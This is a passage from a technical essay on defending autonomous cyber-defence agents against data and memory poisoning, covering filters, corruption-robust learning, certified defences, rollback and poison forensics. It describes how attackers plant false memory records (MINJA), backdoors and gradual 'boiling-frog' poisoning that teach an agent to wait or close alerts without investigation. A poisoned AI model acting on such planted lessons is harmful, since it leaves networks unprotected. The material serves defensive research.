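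C-MADF analyses past telemetry to estimate which events cause which others. It combines this causal model with a predefined set of investigation stages to produce a map of permitted steps. For instance, the agent must collect the required evidence after a first alert before it can take a disruptive response. Two policies then choose among the permitted actions. One is rewarded mainly for stopping threats and the other for opposing unjustified disruption. If they disagree too much, or if a combined score for the quality of the explanation and evidence is too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

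Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of network traffic recorded in a laboratory. It wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of benign cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other detectors, and found 96.1 per cent of attacks. The false-positive rate rose to 59.4 per cent without the causal model and to 21.2 per cent without the cautious policy.

The published rates imply that the test data contained about six attacks for every benign case. On a network with a thousand benign cases for each attack, the same rates would produce 18 false alarms for every real one, so the system would still interrupt people often.

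The paper's claims about misleading telemetry go further than its tests. It defines an attacker who can distort, delay or replay part of the telemetry and add a limited share of false entries to the history, but it doesn't report results for specific levels of distortion or poisoning. By its main theorem, if the chance of a causally invalid step is at most q at each of T steps, the expected number of such steps is at most qT. For a q of 0.02 and ten steps, this bound is 0.2. But q depends on how accurate the causal model is, and the system learns that model from the history the attacker may have poisoned. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge that poisoning could degrade the model and that its robustness under sustained poisoning needs further study.

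A map of permitted steps would also protect against some false records better than others. It could stop a language-model agent from isolating a healthy server based on one old case. But it would do little against the backup record, which leads the agent to wait, unless the map also required evidence before the agent could close a case.

### What deleting a record leaves behind

Text in a memory is much easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network. An analyst can read the record about the backup, see when the agent wrote it, check it against the database's logs, and delete it so that the agent can no longer retrieve it. Removing the same lesson from a trained network would require restoring an earlier version, retraining or unlearning, and it would be hard to confirm that the lesson was gone.

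Deleting a false record is enough only if nothing else depends on it. Suppose that, before the analyst finds the record, the agent has summarised the month's database alerts and noted that copying during backups is normal. It has then used the summary to write a procedure for closing such alerts without investigation, closed six more alerts under that procedure, and saved each as a success. Deleting the first record leaves the summary, the procedure and the six cases in place, so the agent will keep closing such alerts, with more support for doing so than it had at the start.

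MINJA is designed to produce derived records of this kind. The earliest records contain the attacker's explanation and are the easiest to spot. The later ones contain a normal question and the agent's own false reasoning, which the agent copied from the earlier records. An analyst who searches for the explanation and deletes every match would remove the earliest records but leave the later ones, which do the most harm.

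To find derived records, the system has to log which stored records the agent read each time it wrote a new one. An operator can then follow these links from the false record, delete or quarantine everything that descends from it, and rebuild the summaries from what remains. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related method for diagnosing faults, in which splitting the work into four logged stages made it possible to find the failed stage, correct it and rerun the rest. Rebuilding a memory would require the original incident data, which the organisation may no longer have if it kept only the summaries.

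Following the links can also flag far too many records. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 records, one of them false, and the agent reads five records picked at random before it writes each new one. By the time the memory has doubled, about 30 records on average will be the false one or its descendants. Real agents retrieve similar records, not random ones, so the descendants would be concentrated among cases like the original. Many descendants would still be correct, because the agent also read four other records and the current telemetry, and may have ignored the false one. The links show only which records the agent read. To find out whether the false record changed a decision, the operator would have to run that decision again without the false record and its descendants. Even then, a different result might have another cause, because language models don't always give the same answer twice.

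## Filtering and limiting what the agent learns

The simplest way to keep an intruder from poisoning what a defence agent learns is to freeze the agent, so that it keeps running the policy its operators tested before deployment. At some sites the operators have little choice anyway. Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, a poster on British research into these agents, expects them to run at remote sites where poor connectivity and rules on safety and security restrict live retraining.

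The main argument against freezing, also made in the poster, is that a well-resourced military adversary is more likely to use an attack nobody has seen before. Networks also change. In Hammar and colleagues' test, the mix of alerts shifted partway through, and a frozen defender would have kept judging alerts by the old mix.

Broader training before deployment makes up for some of this. Miles reports that researchers used GPT-4 to write 80 network layouts, averaging 24 computers each, and that agents trained on more of these layouts did better on unfamiliar ones. BAE Systems trained a weighted group of defenders against attackers that learned to beat them. It measured how much an attacker could gain by switching from its current methods to the best ones it could find against the defenders. On CAGE 2 the gain fell from 39.5 to −12.5, so the attacker's search no longer found anything better.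 But these attackers could use only the moves the simulator included, and a frozen agent may still be helpless against a technique that nobody simulated.

Periodic retraining on reviewed data is a compromise between continuous online learning and no learning after deployment. An agent that polls its network every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, about half a million a month, so reviewers have to concentrate on incidents and on records that would change the policy. They also need to compare each batch with much older data, because an attacker who shifts the data gradually (a "boiling-frog" attack) changes so little between retrainings that consecutive batches look alike. Even careful reviewers may approve records that are accurate but misleading, such as those left by an intruder who breaks back in after every restoration. An agent retrained monthly also cannot learn from a new attack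 until the next retraining, which may be almost a month away.

### Removing suspicious records

For an agent that does learn in service, the most obvious defence is an outlier filter, which discards records that differ too much from the rest. This assumes that poisoned records look unusual and that the filter's definition of normal is sound. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters whose settings came from the whole training set, including the poisoned records, and designed attacks that got past such filters. The inversion defence described earlier has a similar weakness, since it checks readings against what the agent has already learned.

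A filter also needs a cut-off. According to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), most robust methods set it using the exact share of contaminated data, which a defender rarely knows. Suppose the filter discards the most unusual 5 per cent of 10,000 records. If 100 are poisoned and it catches them all, it also discards 400 clean records, which are among the rarest events the agent has seen. If 1,000 are poisoned, at least 500 get through.

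Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used timing to find attacks in training data. They divided about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small anomaly detector, which they call a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then votes on every packet, and a packet stays in the training data only if the share of "abnormal" votes is no higher than a threshold V. The method assumes that each attack is brief. If an attack occurs in a share N of the slices, only the micro-models from those slices have learned to accept it, so the vote removes it when

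N < 1 − V

Dividing 500 hours of data into five-hour slices gives 100 micro-models. With V at 0.8, the vote removes a two-day worm outbreak, which affects about ten slices. But it keeps an attack that an intruder repeats once a day, because the data covers nearly 21 days and the attack appears in about 21 slices. It also removes a weekly backup, which appears in only three. Raising V far enough to keep the backup would also keep any attack that appears in three slices.

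Cleaning the training data increased the average detection rate fivefold in Cretu and colleagues' experiments. They acknowledge that this fails against persistent attacks, and suggest that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, which helps if another site has seen the same attack and found it abnormal. Their detector was meant to learn only normal traffic, so the cleaning was meant to remove attacks. A defence agent also has to learn how to respond to attacks, and for that it needs some of the records that the cleaning removes.

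Reject on negative impact (RONI) instead filters records by their effect on the model. The defender trains the model with and without a record, tests both versions on a trusted set of examples, and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy. For a defence agent, the defender would naturally compare returns over many simulated intrusions, but returns vary by chance. If their standard deviation is 10, the defender needs about 800 runs of each version before a one-point difference in mean return reaches two standard errors. Testing every record this way is impractical, and testing in batches can let clean records mask the harm done by a few poisoned ones.

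RONI also catches only the damage the trusted set exposes, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the set. The trusted set may not be clean either. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies attackers who contaminate training data by up to 10 per cent but leave the calibration data alone. According to the paper, assuming clean calibration data may be optimistic, because a compromise of the plant's data archive could affect both.

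### Smaller steps and trial copies

An operator can also accept every record but limit how far one update changes the policy. In the earlier Q-learning example, three undetected intrusions lowered the value of waiting from 0.5 to below −0.1, the value of restoring. If the operator caps each change at 0.05, the same shift takes 13 updates. An attacker who stages misleading events then needs more than four times as many, but the agent also needs 13 real intrusions to learn to respond.

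A cap of this kind slows the attacker but doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves, much like the parameter n in the toy detector. To limit the total movement, the operator can set a maximum distance from the last reviewed policy. This limits the damage between reviews if small changes in the model cause only small changes in behaviour, but that isn't guaranteed. When two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny change can reverse the agent's choice between them.

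Operators can also have a trial copy of the agent learn from live events while the serving agent keeps the old policy, and promote the copy only after checks. Cretu and colleagues describe a similar approach for individual packets. They send suspicious traffic to a heavily monitored duplicate of the server, which shows with high accuracy whether a packet contains an attack. The duplicate is too slow to handle all traffic. It would also help little against poisoning with harmless requests, because it tests what a packet does to a server, not what an agent would learn from it.

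Another problem with a trial copy is that it receives only the results of the serving agent's actions. If the copy would have waited where the serving agent restored a machine, the record does not show what would have happened. Operators can list the cases where the two policies disagree and try those in a simulator. The three-machine network has only eight states to compare, but the version of CAGE 2 with 52-bit observations has about 4.5 quadrillion possible observations. Operators can check only a sample of these, and the sample may not include a backdoor's trigger.

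### When filters fail in online learning

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when four standard defences stop an attacker. Their learner is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. After each example that passes the filter, it adjusts the weights slightly to improve the fit.

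They considered two attackers, both of whom know the defence. The semi-online attacker knows the entire data stream in advance, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere, and wants the classifier to end up with particular weights. The fully online attacker knows only the data so far, can insert examples only at fixed positions, and wants the classifier to make errors throughout the stream. An intruder on a network is closer to the fully online attacker.

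The four defences restrict the attacker's examples in different ways:

- The *norm limit* rejects examples whose features are too large overall.
- The *labelling oracle* lets the attacker choose the features, but a person or a tool assigns the label.
- The *centroid rule* rejects examples too far from the average of their class.
- The *slab rule* measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.

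A classifier with one feature shows why the filter's cut-off matters. Suppose the feature averages +2 for attacks and −2 for harmless events, and the classifier reports an attack when the feature times the weight is positive. If the filter accepts only examples within 1 of their class average, every accepted attack has a positive value and every accepted harmless event a negative one. All of these push the weight up, so the attacker can't make it negative, however many examples get in. If the filter accepts examples within 2.5, the attacker can submit an event at −0.5 labelled as an attack. This pushes the weight down, and enough repetitions make it negative.

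Wang and colleagues prove the general version for the semi-online attacker. Poisoning is rapid if, for either class, the filter accepts examples close to zero on every feature, because the attacker can then find an acceptable example that pushes the weights in any chosen direction. "Rapid" means that getting ten times closer to the target weights takes only a fixed number of extra examples. The norm limit always allows rapid poisoning. The centroid and slab rules allow it when their cut-offs are loose, but tight cut-offs make the target unreachable under certain conditions. With a labelling oracle, the outcome depends on whether correctly labelled examples exist in the direction the attacker needs.

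They tested all the defences except the labelling oracle on four data sets: tumour measurements, film reviews and two collections of images. The slab rule was generally the strongest. In the semi-online tests, it could block every attack while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of the clean examples. When the fully online attacker supplied a tenth of the stream, the error rate was usually lowest with a cut-off that kept 70 or 90 per cent of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much. The centroid and slab rules also started from clean data that the attacker could not alter, which many operators would not have.

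The difficulty of the learning problem also mattered. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial tasks, both using the weak norm limit and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The easy task has a single feature, whose sign gives the answer. Every clean example teaches the classifier all it needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. With probability above 0.99, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. This is because a given feature appears about once in 10,000 clean examples, and in between the attacker inserts about 1,000 poisoned ones, each of which can shift all the weights.

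Network defence is probably closer to the hard task. In a year, an agent may see thousands of routine web alerts but only two intrusions through the time server. New examples would quickly correct a false lesson about web alerts, but one about the time server would last much longer. But the proofs apply only to linear classifiers, and Wang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### A limit on the total loss

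*Corruption-robust* reinforcement learning is designed for cases where filters don't keep all the poison out, and places a mathematical limit on the harm. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) divides time into episodes of H steps, each starting afresh. In most episodes the environment follows fixed probabilities, but in C of them an adversary controls both the rewards and what happens after each action. The learner is not told C or which episodes are corrupted.

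They measure the harm as *regret*, the reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. For S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret is at most of the order

(C + 1) × [√(SAT) + AS(C + S)]

multiplied by further factors that depend on H and the logarithm of T. Some loss is unavoidable. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary can cost any learner H in each corrupted episode, or CH in total.

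The method runs several learners in parallel. Learner number ℓ receives each episode with a probability of about 1 in 2^ℓ, so if eight episodes are corrupted, learner 3 receives one of them on average. The learners that receive few episodes learn slowly but are well protected from poisoning. They rule out actions that their estimates show, with high confidence, to be bad, and the faster learners choose from the rest. If poisoning causes errors in a fast learner, a slower one can eventually correct them.

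A network defender cannot treat the bound as a guarantee for a particular system. In the three-machine network, which has eight states and four actions, a year of five-second steps comes to about 6.3 million steps, and the most reward the agent could lose is also 6.3 million. Even with episodes of only ten steps and a single corrupted episode, the full formula gives a figure larger than that maximum. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the true state and that every episode starts afresh, whereas an intruder's foothold persists. It does provide a way to design a learner whose performance degrades gradually as corruption increases, without being told how much corruption to expect.

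Later work has improved the dependence on C. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 result of order √T + C for corrupted transitions, in which corruption adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. For the year above and C = 100, this gives roughly 2,600 instead of 250,000, ignoring all other factors. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order U + √(UC), so four times the corruption only doubles the second term. But U contains the fourth power of the number of states, which makes the bound useless for any realistic network.

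Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study an attacker who changes a reward after seeing which action the learner took. The learner faces a *bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward but has no changing state to manage. Many algorithms for such problems give more weight to the results of rare actions, to make up for seeing so few of them. An attacker can exploit this by corrupting only those results. If the learner picks an action 1 per cent of the time, any corruption of that action's reward is multiplied by 100. This weakness may matter for defence agents, because isolating an important server is both rare and drastic. Di and Gu's algorithm limits the loss from corruption to nearly the theoretical minimum, but the defender has to know how much corruption the attacker can apply in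 total.

### Certified decisions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee about individual decisions. It applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored records rather than by acting, so it suits periodic retraining better than continuous updating. Each record is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode.

1. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, based only on the trajectory's own contents.
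2. The defender trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In service, the 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding one poisoned trajectory can affect only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 35 policies vote to restore a server and 15 vote to wait. Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 20 by two, so nine added trajectories can't change the decision, whatever they contain. Replacing a trajectory can change two votes, because it removes one trajectory and adds another, so the same lead protects against four replacements.

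Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. This improved the guarantees in the game Freeway, where the right action seldom changes from one step to the next, but often did not in the game Breakout or a driving task. It might not suit a defence agent, because a single alert can change the right response. They calculate a guaranteed minimum for the total reward by searching every course of events that the poison could lead to. That calculation assumes a given action always has the same result, which is not true of a network with users and intruders. They warn users not to trust the guarantee blindly when an attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm.

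Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove some of these restrictions. They add random noise during training so that no small set of records can greatly alter the resulting policy. If the agent would have earned an average return J without poisoning, then with up to r changed records it earns at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

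where b is the largest possible return, and ε and δ measure how much r records can influence the training. With ε = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the guarantee is half of J. In their experiments, performance fell by no more than 50 per cent with up to 7 per cent of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. Out of 10,000 records, that is 700 instead of less than one.

A guarantee of half the average return may still be too weak for a defender, because an agent could meet it by handling hundreds of routine incidents well and still lose the customer database. Liu and colleagues therefore also certify single actions, as COPA does, and an operator could use this to check the few decisions that matter most.

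Neither method covers an attacker who watches a continuously updated agent and adapts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first general framework for certifying a learner against such an attacker. They assume that each data point is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the poisoned points stay within known limits. One of their defences is *regularisation*, which pulls the model towards a fixed value at every update. In their simplest example, the learner estimates an average, and with regularisation strength σ the estimate settles at the average of the incoming data divided by 1 + σ. If the honest data average 2 and a tenth of the points are poisoned at 12, the attack raises the estimate from 2 to 3 without regularisation, and from 1.6 to 2.4 with σ = 0.25. Regularisation therefore reduces the attacker's influence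 by a fifth, but it also makes the estimate a fifth too low when there is no attack. Bose and colleagues choose σ by balancing these two effects, and have worked out certificates only for averages and linear classifiers.

### Telling a new attack from poison

All of these defences also limit what the agent learns from accurate data. If COPA guarantees that nine added trajectories cannot change a decision, whatever they contain, then an agent that mishandles a new kind of intrusion would keep making the same mistake through nine accurate records of it. Corruption-robust learning has a similar problem. When an intruder adopts a new technique, the environment no longer follows the old probabilities, and the theory of Lykouris and colleagues counts each such episode as corrupted. If the technique becomes common, C rises with every episode and the bound soon guarantees nothing. Lykouris and colleagues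 mention later work that counts changes in the environment instead, so that a lasting change counts only once, but a learner that adapts to such a change will also adapt to false data if an attacker sustains the deception.

Outlier filters may remove genuine attack records more readily than poisoned ones. An intruder with a new exploit has no reason to make the attack look normal to the filter, except to avoid detection, so the records often look extreme. A poisoner who knows about the filter keeps every event just inside the limit. Tightening the filter then slows the poisoner but also stops the agent learning about the new exploit. The finding that a filter works best when it keeps 70 to 90 per cent of clean examples is less reassuring for a defence agent than for a classifier of film reviews, because the discarded examples could include every record of the new exploit.

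The operator can avoid part of this conflict by setting unusual records aside instead of deleting them, much as some designs keep new material for language-model agents in an untrusted memory. The agent can still respond to the event, for example by planting a decoy or calling an analyst, without changing its policy. Someone then has to find evidence that does not come from the same telemetry, such as findings from a forensic examination of the machine. This would expose an intruder who had staged harmless alarms, but not one who really broke in and left after the agent waited, which would teach the agent that waiting works.

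An operator could also let the agent become quicker to restore a machine after a few incidents, but require a review before it becomes slower to do so. This makes it harder to teach the agent to ignore an intruder, but easier to teach it to interrupt legitimate work, as Chung and Mok did to Autograph. The better setting differs from machine to machine. For a database of customer records, needless restorations may do less harm than a missed intruder. For a public web server that earns the company's income, the operator may prefer to review lessons that make the agent quicker to restore it.

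## Returning the agent to an earlier state

Filters and limits on learning don't stop all poisoning, so operators also need a way to undo what the agent has learned. The simplest is *rollback*, which replaces the current agent with a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its model and memory from an earlier date. If the checkpoint is complete and predates the poisoning, rollback removes the false lesson, along with everything useful the agent has learned since the checkpoint. Operators don't have to work out what the false lesson was, but they do need to know roughly when the poisoning began.

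Operators might leave the agent to correct itself from clean experience instead of restoring an earlier version, but this can fail badly with neural networks. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 experiences, trained its network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences. This training was far more extreme than any sensible design would use, but the result means good data alone may not repair a network that has learned something too thoroughly.

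Rollback can't remove the backdoors that Q-Incept and Daze plant during initial training, because every later copy of the agent contains them. An intruder who can edit the saved copies could also poison them, much as Vyas's InfrectroRL edits a trained model. Operators can reduce this second risk by keeping the copies on storage that accepts new files but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

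A checkpoint needs the agent's network weights, and there is often more than one set. A DDQN agent, for example, has two networks, and if operators restore only one, the agent will keep learning with the other, which is still poisoned.

Many agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences on which they train repeatedly. In some of their tasks, Nikishin and colleagues wiped the agent's entire network every 200,000 steps but kept the buffer. In one of these tasks, the agent recovered its earlier performance within a few thousand steps. Performance suffered badly when they emptied the buffer as well. They were trying to stop agents from relying too heavily on early experience, and did not test poisoning. But since an agent can relearn so quickly from its buffer, it would probably relearn a false lesson just as fast from a poisoned one.

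The earlier Q-learning agent illustrates this. An intruder taught it to wait by breaking back in after a restoration and leaving after a wait. If the operators reset its values to −0.1 for restoring and about −0.17 for waiting but keep the buffer, training on one stored record of each kind changes the values to −0.40 and −0.05. The agent now prefers to wait, without any further action by the intruder. More training on the same records strengthens the preference.

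Each checkpoint therefore needs the buffer from the same time. Operators can rebuild the buffer as it stood on any date from a log of experiences with reliable timestamps, which is less wasteful than saving a full copy every day.

The *optimiser*, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights, can also retain information from past updates. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of recent gradients (the directions in which training has been pushing the weights) and of their squares. According to *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), averages left over from earlier training contaminate later updates, and an agent can waste many updates getting rid of them. At Adam's usual settings, the average gradient keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each update, so less than a tenth is left after 22 updates. The average of the squares, which controls the size of the steps,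 takes about 2,300 updates to shrink as much. Leftover averages are therefore a smaller danger than a poisoned buffer, and operators can easily avoid it by restoring the saved averages or setting them to zero.

The false lesson can also persist outside the agent's learning software. If a detector has drifted until it treats the intruder's traffic as normal, the restored agent will receive no alert, so the checkpoint has to include the detector's thresholds and its model of normal traffic. For a language-model agent, the checkpoint also has to include the incident records and the summaries and procedures derived from them. If agents share what they learn through a central store, as in Kott and colleagues' design, a restored agent may download the false lesson again at its next update.

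### Working out when the poisoning began

Logs can help establish the earliest date on which poisoning could have begun. If investigators establish that an intruder first entered the workstation on 3 March, any poisoning that required control of the workstation began on or after that day. This limit does not apply to poison that an outsider could have sent to a public server. The date may also be wrong, because the intruder may have altered the logs on machines the intruder controlled.

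Once operators know of one bad decision, they can also present the same observation to older checkpoints of the agent to find out when its answer changed. With 90 daily checkpoints, a binary search takes about seven tests, provided the answer changed only once. But the poisoning starts before the answer changes. In the earlier backdoor example, ten false alarms on the workstation taught the agent to wait whenever a certain traffic pattern appeared. Over the first nine, the value of restoring fell from −0.1 to about −1.94, while the value of waiting stayed at −1.99, so the agent still gave the right answer. Rolling back to the last checkpoint that answered correctly would therefore produce an agent one false alarm away from the same mistake. Comparing the values behind the decisions would reveal the change from the first false alarm onwards, but not whether poisoning or legitimate experience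 caused it.

A more ambitious method starts from the bad decision and searches the training data for the records that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents such a tool for classifiers. It needs the model, all the training data and one input that the model got wrong.

1. For each training example, the tool calculates how the model's final layer would change if the model were pushed to know nothing about that example.
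2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
4. It repeats the process on what is left until it can set nothing more aside.

The tool examines groups because poisoned examples usually work together and each contributes little. An older method that estimates the influence of single examples achieved less than 69 per cent precision and recall on a small image task, and had not finished on a large one after 15 days.

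Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and data set, with 1,000 runs of each. At least 98.4 per cent of the examples it identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poison, in between 2 and 209 minutes. For one of the tasks, a malware classifier trained on 600,000 examples, the figures were 99.2 and 98.2 per cent respectively. Attackers who tried to hide from the tool mostly spoiled their own attacks. In one case, adding 10,000 decoy examples reduced the tool's precision from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent but cut the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 21 per cent. The tool also correctly ruled out poisoning in every tested case of evasion or ordinary error, which is useful to know before a rollback because a rollback does nothing against evasion.

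An operator could turn the result into a date by looking up when the flagged records arrived, but even a small error rate can make the earliest date misleading. If the tool flags 1,000 records with 98.4 per cent precision, 16 of them are wrongly flagged. If those 16 are spread evenly over the past year, the oldest will on average be about 340 days old, even if the poisoning began last week. The operator should therefore look for the date when flagged records become frequent and ignore isolated earlier ones. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might stage an error that makes the tool flag an innocent source, and that blaming anyone requires trustworthy records of where the data came from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has since extended this kind of forensics to models that several parties train jointly.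 Its method identifies the party responsible, which may be easier to act on than a date.

### Tracing lessons in reinforcement learning

These tools assume a fixed set of training data, but what an RL agent learns affects what it does next and therefore what data it collects. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first method for tracing what an agent learns in online RL back to its training records. It handles the changing data by explaining each update only from the latest batch of experience. The method scores a record by whether it pushes the weights towards making a chosen action more likely. An operator with a checkpoint for every batch could use these scores to find which records in each one pushed the agent towards waiting, but the scores would leave out effects that pass from one batch to the next.

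A record's later effects can reverse its apparent value. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found experiences in a simulated moon landing that looked harmful in the short term but helped the agent in the long run, and others that did the opposite. Their method follows a record's influence through later updates. On two simulated robots, its predictions of the effects of removing groups of records had correlations of about 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect. A simpler method had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14. The test covered only two rounds of training, so neither method seems ready to determine when an attack began if it started months ago.

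Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested tracing methods on a planted behaviour. A small language model received bonus rewards for answering one nonsense word with another, but only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. Several methods seemed to find the responsible records at more than four times the rate expected by chance. However, ranking the steps by update size alone did as well or better in two of the three runs. Among the early steps in which the model had learned anything, no method did noticeably better than random choice. A baseline modelled on the approach of Hu and colleagues scored zero because it looked only at recent records and the poison was early.

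This is a single-author study of a small model, but it suggests that dating poisoning by the size of an agent's updates would be a mistake. Large updates show when an agent was learning a lot, as a defence agent does when it meets a new attack. An operator who treated them as signs of poisoning could discard the agent's most valuable lessons.

It may not be possible to give a useful start date for slow poisoning. In the toy detector described earlier, an attacker who supplies a fifth of the points gradually drags the centre towards a limit of 0.25r. If the attack he wants to hide lies at 1.2r and n = 1,000, the detector starts to accept it after about 2,000 points, on average. Because the centre moves fastest at the beginning, going back 1,000 points from there undoes less than a third of the drift. Only a checkpoint from before the poisoning began undoes all of it, and the attacker's first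 points looked like ordinary variation.

### How far to go back

When the date is uncertain, operators have to weigh the learning they discard against the risk of keeping the poison. A simple model with invented numbers makes this tradeoff explicit. Going back *a* days costs *k* for each day of lost learning. If the poisoning began more than *a* days ago, the restored agent still contains the false lesson and causes harm *H*. Suppose the age of the poisoning follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so that recent dates are the most likely and the chance that it is older than *a* days is e^(−a/m). The expected cost is then

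C(a) = ka + H e^(−a/m)

An extra day of rollback costs *k* and reduces the expected harm by (H/m)e^(−a/m). It is worth going further back until the two are equal, which happens at

a = m ln(H/(km))

With m = 10 days, H = 500 and k = 5, the best choice is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days.

| Days back | Lost learning | Expected harm from remaining poison | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
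| 10 | 50 | 184 | 234 |
| 23 | 115 | 50 | 165 |
| 40 | 200 | 9 | 209 |
| 90 | 450 | less than 1 | 450 |

A 90-day reset almost certainly removes the poison, but the overall loss is nearly as great as from doing nothing. The best reset leaves a 10 per cent chance that the false lesson survives. It goes further back when the harm, *H*, is greater, but each tenfold increase in *H* adds only 23 days.

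Finding out more precisely when the poisoning began can help more than improving the choice of *a*, the number of days to roll back. If investigators prove that the poisoning is at most 12 days old, a 12-day rollback removes it for certain, at a loss of 60. A wrong guess about the poisoning's average age does fairly little harm. If the true mean is 30 days and the operators assume 10, they go back 23 days at an expected loss of 347, compared with 331 for the best choice, 36 days.

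So far the model assumes that the agent is poisoned. If the alarm is true only with probability *p*, the expected harm is *pH* instead of *H*. At *p* = 0.5, the best rollback shrinks to 16 days, with a total expected loss of about 130, compared with 250 for doing nothing. The best rollback shrinks to zero when *pH* = *km*, which here means *p* = 0.1. Below that threshold, any rollback is expected to lose more than it saves. Many alarms would fall well below it. For example, a monitor that raises 170 false alarms a day and one true one gives *p* = 0.006, so operators would need further evidence before acting on any single alarm.

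*Replay* can recover some of the lost learning. Operators train the restored agent again on stored events from after its checkpoint, leaving out the ones they distrust. If this recovers 60 per cent of what the rollback discarded, each day rolled back adds 2 to the total loss instead of 5. The best rollback then lengthens to 32 days, and the total loss falls to 84.

The stored events may include the poison, however. Let *q* be the probability that replay brings back a false lesson that the rollback had removed. The cost becomes

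2a + H [e^(−a/m) + q(1 − e^(−a/m))]

The lowest possible cost is about 108 at *q* = 0.05 and reaches 165, the cost of a rollback without replay, at about *q* = 0.17. Above that, the operators would do better to skip replay. Nobody has measured *q* for a defence agent. It is probably high when the poison consists of accurate but misleading events, such as the intruder's well-timed departures, because these pass the same checks as ordinary events. As with a trial copy, the stored events show only the results of actions that the serving agent took, which in this case was poisoned.

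The model treats harm as all or nothing, which suits a backdoor better than gradual drift. It assumes that a complete checkpoint exists for every day, that the attacker does not poison the agent again, and that operators can measure lost learning and harm on the same scale. It also treats every day's learning as equally valuable. But an agent may learn little for weeks and then learn to stop a new attack in an afternoon, so going back one more day may erase almost no useful learning or a great deal.

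### How quickly an old checkpoint goes out of date

Losing a day's learning matters more when attackers change quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, gives one indication of their pace. It reports on the length of the cyber tasks that leading AI models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

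At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the task length grows by about 12 per cent in 23 days and 55 per cent in 90. It is reasonable to infer that old checkpoints will lose value faster as attackers gain access to such models. If this faster loss doubled *k* from 5 to 10, the best rollback would shorten from 23 days to 16 and its cost would rise from 165 to 261. But the inference goes well beyond what AISI measured. Its tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and it says the results do not show how these abilities translate to defended networks. Longer tasks also may not involve techniques that are new to a defence agent.

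A small change in the attacker can defeat a defender that learned too narrowly. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a CAGE 2 defender that chooses between policies specialised for different intruders. When one intruder slowed down, the defender chose the wrong policy and performed very badly.

### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

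A restored agent must relearn the recent attacks, and in doing so it may lose skills that the checkpoint preserved. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them for a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on how similar the tasks are. A well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the experiments of *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), it reduced forgetting but did not stop it.

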